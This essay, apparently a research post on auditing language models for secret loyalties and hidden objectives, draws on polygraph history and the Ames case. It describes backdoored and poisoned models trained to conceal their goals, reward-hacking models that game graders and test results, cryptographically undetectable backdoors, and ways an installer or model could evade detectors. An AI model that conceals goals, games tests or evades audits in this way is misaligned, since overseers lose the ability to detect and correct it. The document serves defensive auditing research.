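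An auditor can ask a model two questions that are identical except for a name, whereas a polygraph examiner's comparison question never matches the accusation exactly. Lamerton and Roger used the automated auditor Petri to hold 20 conversations about the true principal and 20 about each of four other politicians. When they gave Petri both the principal's identity and the activation conditions, the true principal stood out from the others on three of the four scales Petri used to rate harmful behaviour.

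An auditor can also ask the same model about different goals, as Hollinsworth and colleagues did when they tested their model organisms' denials. This comparison doesn't need a second model, but the auditor has to guess the right goal.

### LoyalLens and the clean twin

2vane's LoyalLens, a small hackathon project from 2026, directly tested the idea of a clean twin. It trained pairs of small language models on the same prompts, one model in each pair with answers that favoured a fictional principal and the other with neutral answers. The two sets of training data differed in only about 120 tokens.

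LoyalLens then gave both models identical prompts and used a linear probe to tell their activations apart. The probe reached an AUROC of 1.00, even on prompts unrelated to the principal. The result held in two model families, Qwen2.5 and SmolLM2. If a loyalty always left such a mark, an auditor could find it without knowing what triggers it, which black-box auditors have failed to do.

But besides the suspect model, LoyalLens's auditing command requires a clean reference model and the name of the principal, and a real auditor may have neither. Because the probe's direction doesn't transfer between principals, an auditor can't train the probe on a fictional company and use it to look for loyalty to a real state. 2vane therefore claims to detect loyalty to a particular principal, not loyalty in general.

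The LoyalLens project contrasts its perfect score with the 0% detection rate of Lamerton and Roger's black-box audits, and attributes the difference to white-box access alone. The comparison is unfair because LoyalLens used different models, had a clean twin for each, and was given the principal's identity, which the black-box auditors who scored 0% did not have.

LoyalLens has a second measure, the Principal Exchange Rate, which is meant to distinguish a model that merely likes a principal from one that treats the principal's interests as a reason to act. It gives the model a series of decisions and, leaving out one further term, fits the line

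y = α + β × m.

Here y is how strongly the model favours the principal, calculated from the probabilities of its possible answers, and m is how much is at stake for the principal. A positive α means that the model favours the principal even when nothing is at stake, and a positive β means that it favours the principal more as the stakes rise.

Suppose m is 0 for a trivial purchase and 10 for a contract that would save the principal's company. A model with α = 2 and β = 0 favours the company by 2 in both cases. A model with α = 0 and β = 0.5 is neutral about the purchase but favours the company by 5 on the contract.

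LoyalLens found that the models favoured the principal, but raising the stakes didn't make them favour it more. A fixed preference like this can still serve someone's interests, and it may count as a secret loyalty if someone installed it secretly. But it is much simpler than the disposition that worries researchers most, in which a model looks for opportunities to help its principal and weighs them. The perfect AUROC therefore doesn't show that a probe can detect that kind of loyalty.

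### Why perfect separation is weaker than it looks

Any two fine-tunes have different weights, and a probe can search thousands of activation values for a difference between the models. Suppose the activations vary by only 0.001 from prompt to prompt along one direction, and training happens to shift one model's activations by 0.01 along it. A probe that reads this direction will separate the two models perfectly, even if the shift doesn't affect what either model writes.

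2vane accepts that perfect separation shows only that two fine-tunes can be told apart, but argues that only the 120 or so tokens that differ could have caused the separation here. This is a good explanation of the cause, but it doesn't settle what the probe detects. Those tokens may have made the model keener on the principal, but they may also have changed something incidental, such as how it handles an unfamiliar name. Training two neutral models whose data also differ in 120 tokens would help to check this. If a probe separates those perfectly too, an AUROC of 1.00 is weak evidence that the probe detects loyalty.

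A probe has to be tested on pairs of models it wasn't trained on, because testing more prompts on the same models doesn't show whether it can detect allegiance in others. Similarly, a classifier given 1,000 photographs of a spy and 1,000 of an honest colleague could learn to tell the two apart perfectly just by learning their faces. A researcher would have to show it new people to find out whether it could recognise spies. When 2vane tested the probe on new pairs of models with a different principal, it failed.

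Training on a narrow subject can also leave an unusually strong mark, as it did in the early version of the secret-word experiment. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) studied 33 model organisms, including some that had learned false facts about baking and others that gave risky financial advice. They ran each model and its original version on 10,000 random texts and averaged the difference in activations over the first five tokens. When they converted this difference into words, many of the words concerned the subject of the training, although the texts did not.

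An AI agent that saw these results identified the general subject of the training for 91% of the models. The best agent without the results did so for 39%, even though it could ask the models ten times as many questions.

These marks largely disappeared when the team mixed enough unrelated text into the training data. With equal amounts of original and unrelated text, no agent reliably identified even the general subject. Some models also learned the false facts less well, so the marks may have faded partly because there was less to detect. The kind of broad training that turns a language model into a chatbot left few or no readable marks.

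LoyalLens avoids part of this problem because its clean twin had the same narrow training. But the mark its probe finds on unrelated prompts may still depend on that training being narrow. *How to train your model organism* (2026) proposes checking for this by comparing a model organism with its base model on general prompts, where the model organism's activations should show no obvious, unrealistic signals.

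### Comparing models that aren't twins

An auditor who lacks a clean twin of the suspect model can compare it with an unrelated model. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, compared Alibaba's Qwen3-8B with Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct using a crosscoder, which breaks down the activations of two models into a common set of features. Their version also reserves some features for each model, to capture anything that only one of them represents.

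One of the features the crosscoder assigned only to Qwen concerned alignment with the Chinese Communist Party, and one it assigned only to Llama concerned American exceptionalism, although the crosscoder was not set up to look for political features.

On artificial data with known answers, the method found more of the real differences than a standard crosscoder but usually also reported more false ones. Jiralerspong and Bricken consider this worthwhile for safety audits, where missing a real difference is worse than checking a false one. But the crosscoder for Qwen and Llama had 131,072 features, so an auditor who had to check even 5% of them would have more than 6,500 to examine.

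This comparison can also miss a loyalty that both models share, perhaps because both were trained on the same poisoned web pages. When it shows a difference, it can't establish whether anyone intended that difference.

### Changing the signal

An auditor can strengthen or weaken a feature inside a model to see whether its behavior changes, whereas a polygraph examiner can't switch off a suspect's racing heart to see whether the lying stops. When Jiralerspong and Bricken strengthened or weakened the Party feature while Qwen was writing, its censorship and its agreement with the Chinese government's positions changed accordingly. Strengthening the American feature made Llama assert American superiority, but weakening it had no clear effect.

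These experiments show that a feature can influence behaviour, but not that it normally does, because a large artificial push may put a model into a state that never arises in ordinary use. Removing a signal is often a better test. Minder and colleagues found the direction in which a fine-tuned model's activations differed from the original's, and reset only that part of the activations to its original value. For example, if the direction were the first of two numbers, and the activations were (5, 2) in the fine-tuned model and (1, 3) in the original, the result would be (1, 2).

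All three models tested became worse at predicting the text they had been fine-tuned on, so they had been using the difference. Two also became better at predicting ordinary text. This suggests the difference was a form of overfitting, meaning the models had learned their narrow training data too specifically.

An auditor could do the same with a probe for loyalty. If removing the direction the probe reads also removes the slanted advice, the probe has found something the loyalty depends on. If the advice stays slanted, the probe may have found only a by-product, or the model may have another way to produce the slant. LoyalLens's published tools don't include such a test.

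### Four teams and one hidden objective

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues describe the 2025 exercise at Anthropic in which three of four teams uncovered a model's hidden objective. The model's objective was to do whatever it believed would score well with reward models, the automated graders developers use in training, even when users wouldn't want it. This objective did not involve serving a principal.

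The team first trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku on invented documents about 52 flaws in these graders, such as giving higher marks to recipes that contain chocolate. They then rewarded the model for exploiting 47 of the flaws, and it began to exploit the other five. This is good evidence that it had learned a general objective instead of 47 separate habits. They also trained it to conceal the objective when questioned.

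Four teams investigated without knowing any of this. The organisers planned to give each team about three days, but the fourth got only about two. To succeed, a team had to explain the model's odd habit of ending poems with verses about the poem itself and identify more than 90% of the flaws.

| Team | Access | Hours until the key discovery | Total researcher-hours | Found the objective? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
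| 1 | Weights and training data | 1.5 | 1.5 | Yes |
| 2 | Weights and training data | 11 | 31 | Yes |
| 3 | Weights and training data, but no sparse autoencoders | 6 | 10 | Yes |
| 4 | Conversations with the model only | More than 14 | More than 70 | No |

The key discovery for all three successful teams was the invented documents, which made up only one in 10,000 texts in the sample of early training data they received.

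The first team, a single researcher, used a sparse autoencoder. When the researcher entered a sentence about an AI model with "potentially concerning behaviors", a feature for flaws in reward models activated, and the training texts linked to that feature included the documents. The second team found a similar feature after cataloguing the model's odd habits.

The third team did not use the model's weights. It wrote the start of the model's reply as a supposedly private note about what not to mention, then sampled hundreds of continuations. Some included references to reward models and a nonexistent Oxford study, which gave the team words to search for in the training data. Searching for the name of an invented person led the team to the documents slightly sooner, but that shortcut would probably not work in a real audit.

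The third team succeeded with only conversations and training data, so access to the data seems to have mattered more than access to the weights. Marks and colleagues found that an ordinary search by meaning could have replaced the first team's sparse autoencoder, though the autoencoder did better on some other prompts. The fourth team could in principle have succeeded too, since the model would describe the Oxford study if asked about it directly. But the team had far more explanations to consider and identified fewer than 15% of the flaws.

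Four teams are too few to rank the methods, especially as they differed in size and experience. The organisers split off the first team only because one researcher found the documents before most colleagues were awake, and they wanted the others to be able to continue. The audit was also easier than many real ones would be, because the crucial facts appeared explicitly in the training data. Marks and colleagues briefly tried comparing the model at different stages of training and strengthening features related to honesty, but neither helped.

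### Reading the training data for a loyalty

Lamerton and Roger tested whether training data would also reveal a secret loyalty. They hid the examples that taught the loyalty among ordinary conversations, in three different proportions. From each mixture, they gave 100 random conversations to a small AI model, Claude Haiku 4.5, which rated how concerning each one was on a scale from 1 to 5. Counting only the top ratings, the results were:

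| Share of training data that was poisoned | Conversations rated 5 | Of these, poisoned |
|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 7 | 5 (71%) |
| 6.25% | 5 | 3 (60%) |
| 3.125% | 3 | 1 (33%) |

As the poison became rarer, a smaller share of the monitor's flags were correct. The monitor doesn't seem to have become less accurate, since it wrongly flagged two conversations each time. The share fell because the base rate did, as happens when a polygraph programme moves from criminal suspects to ordinary employees.

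The three samples together should have contained about 22 poisoned conversations, so the monitor caught roughly 40% of them and wrongly flagged about 2% of the rest. If those rates held when only one conversation in 10,000 was poisoned, the monitor would raise about 500 false alarms for every correct one. These estimates are rough because the counts are so small.

False alarms do less harm here than in polygraph screening, because a reviewer can read a flagged conversation in a few minutes. The monitor can also be useful even if it misses most of the poisoned examples. Lamerton and Roger point out that finding one is enough to start an investigation, and a loyalty like the one they studied takes thousands of examples to install. For this kind of loyalty, reading the data worked much better than questioning the model. The diluted models still acted on the loyalty in 56% to 65% of the conversations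 meant to trigger it, but black-box questioning almost never exposed it.

An attacker can try to make the training data look harmless. In one experiment that Lamerton and Roger cite, a model learned a preference for cats from lists of numbers that would not have looked suspicious to a reader. Minder and colleagues included this model among the 33 they examined, and their agent identified the preference from the activations alone. An auditor who can check both the data and the activations is harder to fool than one who can check only one of them. But outsiders seldom have the training data, and an insider who installs a loyalty may be able to remove the evidence from the records.

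### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that certain backdoors can be undetectable in classifiers, which are models that sort inputs into categories. Polygraph researchers have never had to consider a comparable proof about human spies. In the paper's example, a model approves or rejects loan applications. Whoever trained the model holds a secret key, which they can use to reverse the decision on any application by changing it slightly.

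The paper proves that an attacker can add such a backdoor to any classifier, and that no efficient tester who can only submit inputs and see the outputs can find even one input on which the original and backdoored versions differ. The proof requires only that secure digital signatures are possible, a standard assumption in cryptography.

The other result is more troubling for white-box auditors, because it holds even if they have the weights and the training data. It covers only two simple kinds of model: classifiers built on random Fourier features and networks with a single hidden layer of randomly chosen weights. The attacker trains the model honestly on the correct data and tampers only with the random numbers used in training. The proof assumes that certain mathematical problems are too hard for any computer to solve in a reasonable time. Some of these problems underlie encryption designed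 to withstand quantum computers.

"Undetectable" means that no efficient test can do noticeably better than guessing. Any efficient test would flag backdoored and clean models at practically the same rate, so its AUROC would be about 0.5. If the sensitivity s equals the false positive rate f, the false positive index is (1 − b)/b and the positive predictive value equals the base rate b, so a positive result would give the auditor no evidence that the model is backdoored.

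The paper leaves open whether white-box detection is also impossible for the large networks that developers use today. Those networks start with random weights, but their long training might destroy a backdoor hidden in the random numbers. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) extends the white-box result to deliberately scrambled networks and to language models, but only in theory and under stronger assumptions.

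Whether a defender can detect a backdoor also depends on how the attacker installs it. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers an attacker who can influence a model only through the labels on its training examples. If training can teach the model a rule for which inputs are triggers, a defender with as many labelled examples can learn that rule by running the same training. The attacker therefore cannot use this method to install a rule that is too hard for such a defender to learn.

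Kaneko's result doesn't contradict the 2022 proof, because the white-box attacker in that proof tampers with random numbers instead. Kaneko's result is about reconstructing a trigger rule from known examples, not discovering that a backdoor exists. It suggests that an insider who controls the training code or the weights could hide a backdoor more securely than an outsider who can only poison data.

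A broad secret loyalty probably couldn't have the protection described in the 2022 proof. That protection works because nobody without the key can find an input that reveals the backdoor. A model that looks for chances to help its principal has to behave differently in some situations that don't require a key, and an auditor could come across one. A loyalty that depends on a password could be much better hidden.

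It may also be possible to remove a backdoor without detecting it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a program that adds numbers but gets 15% of sums wrong. To find x + y, the user picks a random number u, has the program compute x + u and y − u, and then has it add the two results. Repeating this with different random values of u and taking the most common answer makes an error very unlikely, even if the program gets x + y wrong when given x and y directly.

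Related methods can provably remove backdoors from models, but only for tasks whose correct answers closely follow certain kinds of mathematical function. Advice on whether to publish documents that would damage a politician has no such structure.

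## What should follow a pass or a fail?

After a test, somebody has to decide whether to use the model, withdraw it or keep investigating. A pass can wrongly discourage further investigation. An officer who was selling CIA secrets to Moscow passed two of the agency's polygraph tests, and the second pass helped to stall the inquiry into him.

### Aldrich Ames

Aldrich Ames began spying for the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, in April 1985. According to the Senate Intelligence Committee's 1994 report on the case, he took a routine polygraph test on 2 May 1986. He reacted consistently when the examiner asked whether a foreign intelligence service had "pitched" him, meaning tried to recruit him. Ames said that his work involved pitching Soviet officials, and that he worried about being pitched in Rome, his next posting. The examiner repeated the questions, judged him truthful and described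 him as "bright [and] direct".

By late 1990, CIA investigators had better grounds for suspecting Ames. A colleague had reported that Ames was living beyond his means, and there was no record of a mortgage on the $540,000 house Ames had bought. The investigators wanted to polygraph him again without alerting him, so they waited until his next routine test was due.

That test began on 12 April 1991. Ames did not react when the examiner asked whether he worked for a foreign intelligence service, but he did react to a question about concealing contacts with foreigners. After several hours the examiner called the test incomplete. Four days later a different examiner repeated the test. Ames no longer reacted to the question about contacts, and he passed. Neither examiner asked him about specific signs of wealth during the test.

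The investigators thought this pass and a background check gave Ames "a clean bill of health". A thin report that seemed to confirm his story about his wife's rich family reassured them further, and in autumn 1991 they paused the inquiry. A joint CIA and FBI unit had meanwhile listed him among 29 employees for priority attention, but it did not request his bank records until June 1992. The records showed large deposits, many of which matched his meetings with a Soviet official. The FBI arrested him on 21 February 1994.

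Ames did his worst damage in 1985, before either test, but passing both helped keep him in work that gave him access to secrets.

Ames reacted in 1986 and in the first session of 1991, which doesn't fit very well with how several polygraph examiners later explained the case. They blamed their colleagues for being too friendly, and argued that without fear of detection Ames had no reason to react, so the charts were invalid. When the FBI reviewed the 1986 charts, it concluded that the CIA had never resolved the reaction about being pitched, and it also saw signs of deception about disclosing classified material.

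The polygraph may therefore have picked up something real, which the CIA then explained away. Although this looks careless in hindsight, an honest officer with the same job could have given the same explanation, and in a workforce with very few spies, most people who react are honest.

### What a pass is worth

The value of a pass depends on how many disloyal subjects would also pass. If a test has sensitivity s and false positive rate f, a disloyal model passes with probability 1 − s and an honest one with probability 1 − f. The second figure is the test's specificity. The odds of disloyalty are the chance that a model is disloyal divided by the chance that it isn't, and a pass changes them as follows:

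odds after a pass = odds before × (1 − s) / (1 − f).

Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 1% chance that a model is disloyal, and the test has a sensitivity of 50% and a specificity of 99%. The odds of disloyalty start at 1 to 99. A pass multiplies them by 0.5/0.99, or about 0.51, which lowers the chance of disloyalty only to about 0.5%. A fail multiplies them by 0.5/0.01, or 50, which raises the chance to about 34%.

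The table gives the chance of disloyalty after a pass for other sensitivities, with the specificity still at 99%:

| Sensitivity | If the chance was 1% before the test | If the chance was 20% before the test |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.81% | 17% |
| 50% | 0.51% | 11% |
| 90% | 0.10% | 2.5% |
| 99% | 0.01% | 0.25% |

The last column better fits investigators who already have grounds for suspicion, as the CIA had in 1991. If they start with a 20% chance that the suspect is a spy, and their test catches half of all spies, a pass lowers that chance to 11%, which doesn't justify ending the investigation.

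AI models pose a further problem because researchers have measured sensitivity only on loyalties and lies they knew about. Suppose a detector catches 90% of the loyalties it was built for, but the auditor thinks it equally likely that a disloyal model has some other kind, which the detector flags no more often than it flags honest models. The detector's average sensitivity is then about 46%, and a pass reduces a 1% suspicion to 0.55% instead of 0.10%. Any number of further passes would leave suspicion at about 0.5%, because the detector can't distinguish models with the other kind of loyalty from honest ones.

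The FAR.AI model that secretly promoted Bird Labs is a real example. The probe caught almost none of the model's false denials to free users, so a pass in those conversations was almost no evidence that the model was honest.

The National Research Council found that many officials in polygraph programmes believed that a person who passes is "cleared". It considered this a danger to national security, since an agency that trusts a pass may relax its other precautions. After the FBI discovered that its agent Robert Hanssen was a spy, it tested about 700 staff, and fewer than 1% had results it could not resolve. The Council thought Hanssen would probably still have done considerable damage before anyone caught him, even if he had taken such a test three times during his 15 years of spying.

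A pass from a weak test should therefore change very little. If a developer would have restricted a model's access to sensitive systems without the test, it should keep the restriction after a pass.

### What a fail should trigger

The Council advised agencies to use a polygraph result "only as a trigger for further testing and investigation", and only together with other information. It compared this to screening for breast cancer. A mammogram is fairly cheap and moderately accurate, and most women with a positive result do not have cancer. The doctor can then order a biopsy, which is more invasive but much more accurate. The Council knew of no more accurate test to follow a polygraph, so the alternative was a detailed security investigation, which is slow and expensive.

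The US Department of Energy's rules at the time followed this principle. Neither the department nor its contractors could punish anyone solely because of a polygraph result. As the Council understood it, further investigation almost always cleared people who had failed, unless they had admitted something during the test.

A high clearance rate among people who fail is not evidence that the investigations work. Investigators should clear nearly everyone if nearly everyone is innocent, but they would also do so if they were bad at finding spies. The Council repeatedly asked for the manual on how officials should weigh polygraph results against other evidence. The department first described it as a restricted document and later as unfinished.

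The Council concluded that the polygraph was not accurate enough for the department to rely on when screening employees. In 2003 the department proposed to keep its programme anyway. In 2006 it issued a new rule that ended general polygraph screening of applicants and employees without a specific cause. The new rule was closer to the advice of a 2002 commission on security at the department's laboratories, which had wanted the polygraph used mainly for investigations.

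Following up on the wrong person also does harm. In 1988, while Ames was still in Rome, the CIA opened an investigation into another employee in his division. The employee had often had trouble getting through polygraph tests, had made damaging admissions during them (though not about security) and was spending far more than their salary. The money turned out to come from a spouse's inheritance. The investigation took a year and occupied the only investigator assigned to find out who had betrayed the CIA's Soviet sources. The CIA also removed the employee from sensitive operations.

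An auditor of AI models has more ways to follow up a fail than a polygraph examiner does. The auditor can, for example, search the training data, which helped three teams expose a hidden objective in the 2025 exercise at Anthropic, or remove the suspicious signal from the model's activations and check whether its behaviour changes. But nobody has measured how often these methods would find a real secret loyalty, so they are not yet as decisive as a biopsy after a cancer screening.

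An investigation that finds nothing is a kind of pass, so the same formula applies. In the earlier example, a fail raised the chance of disloyalty from 1% to 34%. Suppose the developer then investigates, using a method that uncovers 60% of real loyalties and never produces a false discovery. If the investigation finds nothing, the chance falls to 17%, still far higher than before the test. A developer who announced that the investigation had cleared the model would be repeating the CIA's mistake.

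The Senate Intelligence Committee suggested that the CIA should be free to move an employee with access to very sensitive information to less sensitive work "without prejudice" if the person keeps reacting to the questions and an investigation can't explain why. The CIA had done little of this with Ames. Only months before his arrest, a computer upgrade gave him the ability to copy large quantities of classified material onto discs.

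A developer could handle an unresolved fail similarly, by keeping the model away from security-critical code, political advice and the training of other models. But these restrictions might alert whoever installed the loyalty. To avoid alerting Ames, the CIA disguised his 1991 test as routine. A developer that suspects one of its own staff may need to secure the training records before it tells anyone about the result.

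### Deterrence and confessions

A test can be useful without being accurate. If people believe the polygraph catches liars, some may decide not to become spies, and others may confess when an examiner confronts them. Security officials told the Council that the polygraph revealed more disqualifying behaviour than background checks or other methods did.

Such confessions may be valuable, but they are not evidence that the machine can detect lies. Psychologists have studied this with the "bogus pipeline", an interrogation using an inert machine that the subject believes is a polygraph. The Council found no evidence that people confess more readily when the polygraph is real than when it is fake.

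Evidence for deterrence is also scarce. Ames said he might not have started spying in April 1985 if he had known he would face a polygraph the following year. This is only one spy's recollection after his arrest, but it is plausible. But he also said that passing the test in 1986 gave him confidence and reduced his anxiety.

The Council also noted that a test deters people only if they believe it works, but that the officials who run security programmes may believe this too and trust a pass too much. The deterrent effect may also fade once people learn that almost nobody fails, or read research showing that the test is inaccurate.

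A detector for AI models might deter people from installing a loyalty, but it can't deter a model from acquiring one, because the model has no choice in the matter. An employee of an AI company who plans to install a loyalty risks prison, and may give up the plan if an audit has a good chance of exposing it. But detection has to be only the first step, because finding a loyalty does not reveal who put it there. If there is a 50% chance that an audit finds the loyalty and a 20% chance that investigators then identify the culprit, the employee faces only a 10% chance of punishment. Better records of who changed the training data could therefore deter more insiders than a better probe.

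A foreign intelligence service that plants text on public websites has less to fear from either, since its staff are out of reach. But it may still be deterred if it expects auditors to find the loyalty before the developer releases the model.

Unpredictable tests may also deter people more. The Senate Intelligence Committee recommended that the CIA give polygraph tests at random, with little or no notice, and vary the technique. Auditors could similarly test models at unpredictable points in training.

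Confessions are less useful with models than with people. Lamerton and Roger found that a model under pressure may invent a secret objective, so an auditor would need independent evidence that a confession was true.

### Does the detector add anything?

An accurate detector may still be redundant if auditors would have reached the same conclusion without it. Psychologists call the accuracy a test adds to existing evidence its incremental validity. The Council found no study that tried to measure this directly for the polygraph, for example by comparing background checks alone with background checks plus a polygraph test.

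*AuditBench* does make this comparison for AI auditing tools. It built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, and trained them not to admit to the behaviour. One behaviour was a secret loyalty, a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions. An AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. The agent could always chat with the model, and in most conditions it also had one extra tool. It then made ten guesses and succeeded if any was right.

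With chat alone, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. The most useful extra tools were black-box tools that had a second AI model write many varied prompts and collect the answers. The best of them raised the success rate to 58.0%.

White-box tools helped less, and only on the easier models. On models that learned the hidden behaviour from documents describing it and had relatively weak training against confession, five white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with stronger training against confession, the agent did 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points worse with these tools. The second result is more relevant if real installers train their models hard to keep a secret.

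Some of these tools had seemed informative when the researchers examined their output directly. *AuditBench* calls the difference the "tool-to-agent gap" and gives three reasons for it:

- The agent often ignored a tool or used it badly. When it had a tool that let the model continue a piece of raw text, it never used it in two thirds of the runs.
- Misleading output drew the agent away from better ideas. One tool altered activations to make a model more honest, but the altered models often admitted to faults they didn't have. With this tool, the overall success rate fell to 22.3%.
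- The agent sometimes had the right evidence but didn't see what it meant. One model cheated on programming problems by writing code that merely reproduced the expected test results. A sparse autoencoder detected features concerning the format of such problems, but the agent went on asking general questions about puzzles and code.

The CIA had a similar difficulty with Ames. Different people there held his polygraph reactions, his colleague's report and the record of his house purchase, and for years nobody put them together.

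*AuditBench* may understate how much white-box tools could help a better investigator, and it predicts that the gap will narrow as agents improve. But all 56 models were hiding something, so the success rates don't show how often the agent would have accused an honest model. An auditor with ten guesses about an honest model would have to check ten false leads.

A newer tool has produced a better result. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one language model to describe another model's activations in words and a second to reconstruct the activations from the description. A more accurate reconstruction means that the description contains more information about the activations. Agents with this tool were better at auditing a deliberately misaligned model than agents without it, and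 could succeed even without access to the model's training data. This is encouraging, but the test covered only one misaligned model rather than 56.

The tool was also useful in a real audit before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6. It revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not write this down, so an auditor who read only the model's output would have missed them.

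Such cases may become more common. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reported that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has found that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than an earlier model's. As written reasoning becomes less informative, a detector that reads activations adds more information, even if the detector doesn't improve.

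Lindsey thinks it is increasingly urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy techniques that monitor activations directly. The need for them doesn't mean they already work well, and a narrow secret loyalty is probably harder to detect than most kinds of misbehaviour.

### What a test report should state

A decision-maker who learns only that a model "passed" can't tell how much the result is worth. The Council had this problem when researchers at Johns Hopkins University, who were developing software to score polygraph charts, gave it the program but not enough detail for anyone to verify their accuracy claims. The researchers explained that the material was proprietary or the work unfinished. The Council expected the software to be markedly less accurate on new groups of people.

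It recommended that developers of any lie-detection technique test it on subjects they had not used to build it, explain why they excluded any subjects, and publish enough data to calculate both kinds of error, preferably at several thresholds. For a detector of covert allegiance, the report on each test should include at least:

- **The target.** It should name the version of the model, the possible principals and the situations that the auditor tested. A test for loyalty to politicians is no evidence about loyalty to a company.
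- **The error rates.** It should give the sensitivity and false positive rate at the threshold the auditor used, and the number of models (not just conversations) behind each figure.
- **The reference population.** It should describe the disloyal and honest models that produced those error rates, including how their developers trained them.
- **The resistance to evasion.** It should give a separate sensitivity for models that someone has trained to evade detection. It should also state whether the developer had a copy of the detector or had adjusted the model after earlier results.

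For example, an auditor might report that a detector found no sign of loyalty to any of 200 named politicians. At the chosen threshold, the detector had caught 20 of 40 test models with such a loyalty and flagged 3 of 300 honest ones, all of them fine-tunes of the same original model. Nobody had tested it on models trained to evade it, and the developer had a copy of the detector. A reader could conclude from this report that the pass roughly halves the odds of this kind of loyalty, and that it may be much weaker evidence if someone at the company installed the loyalty.
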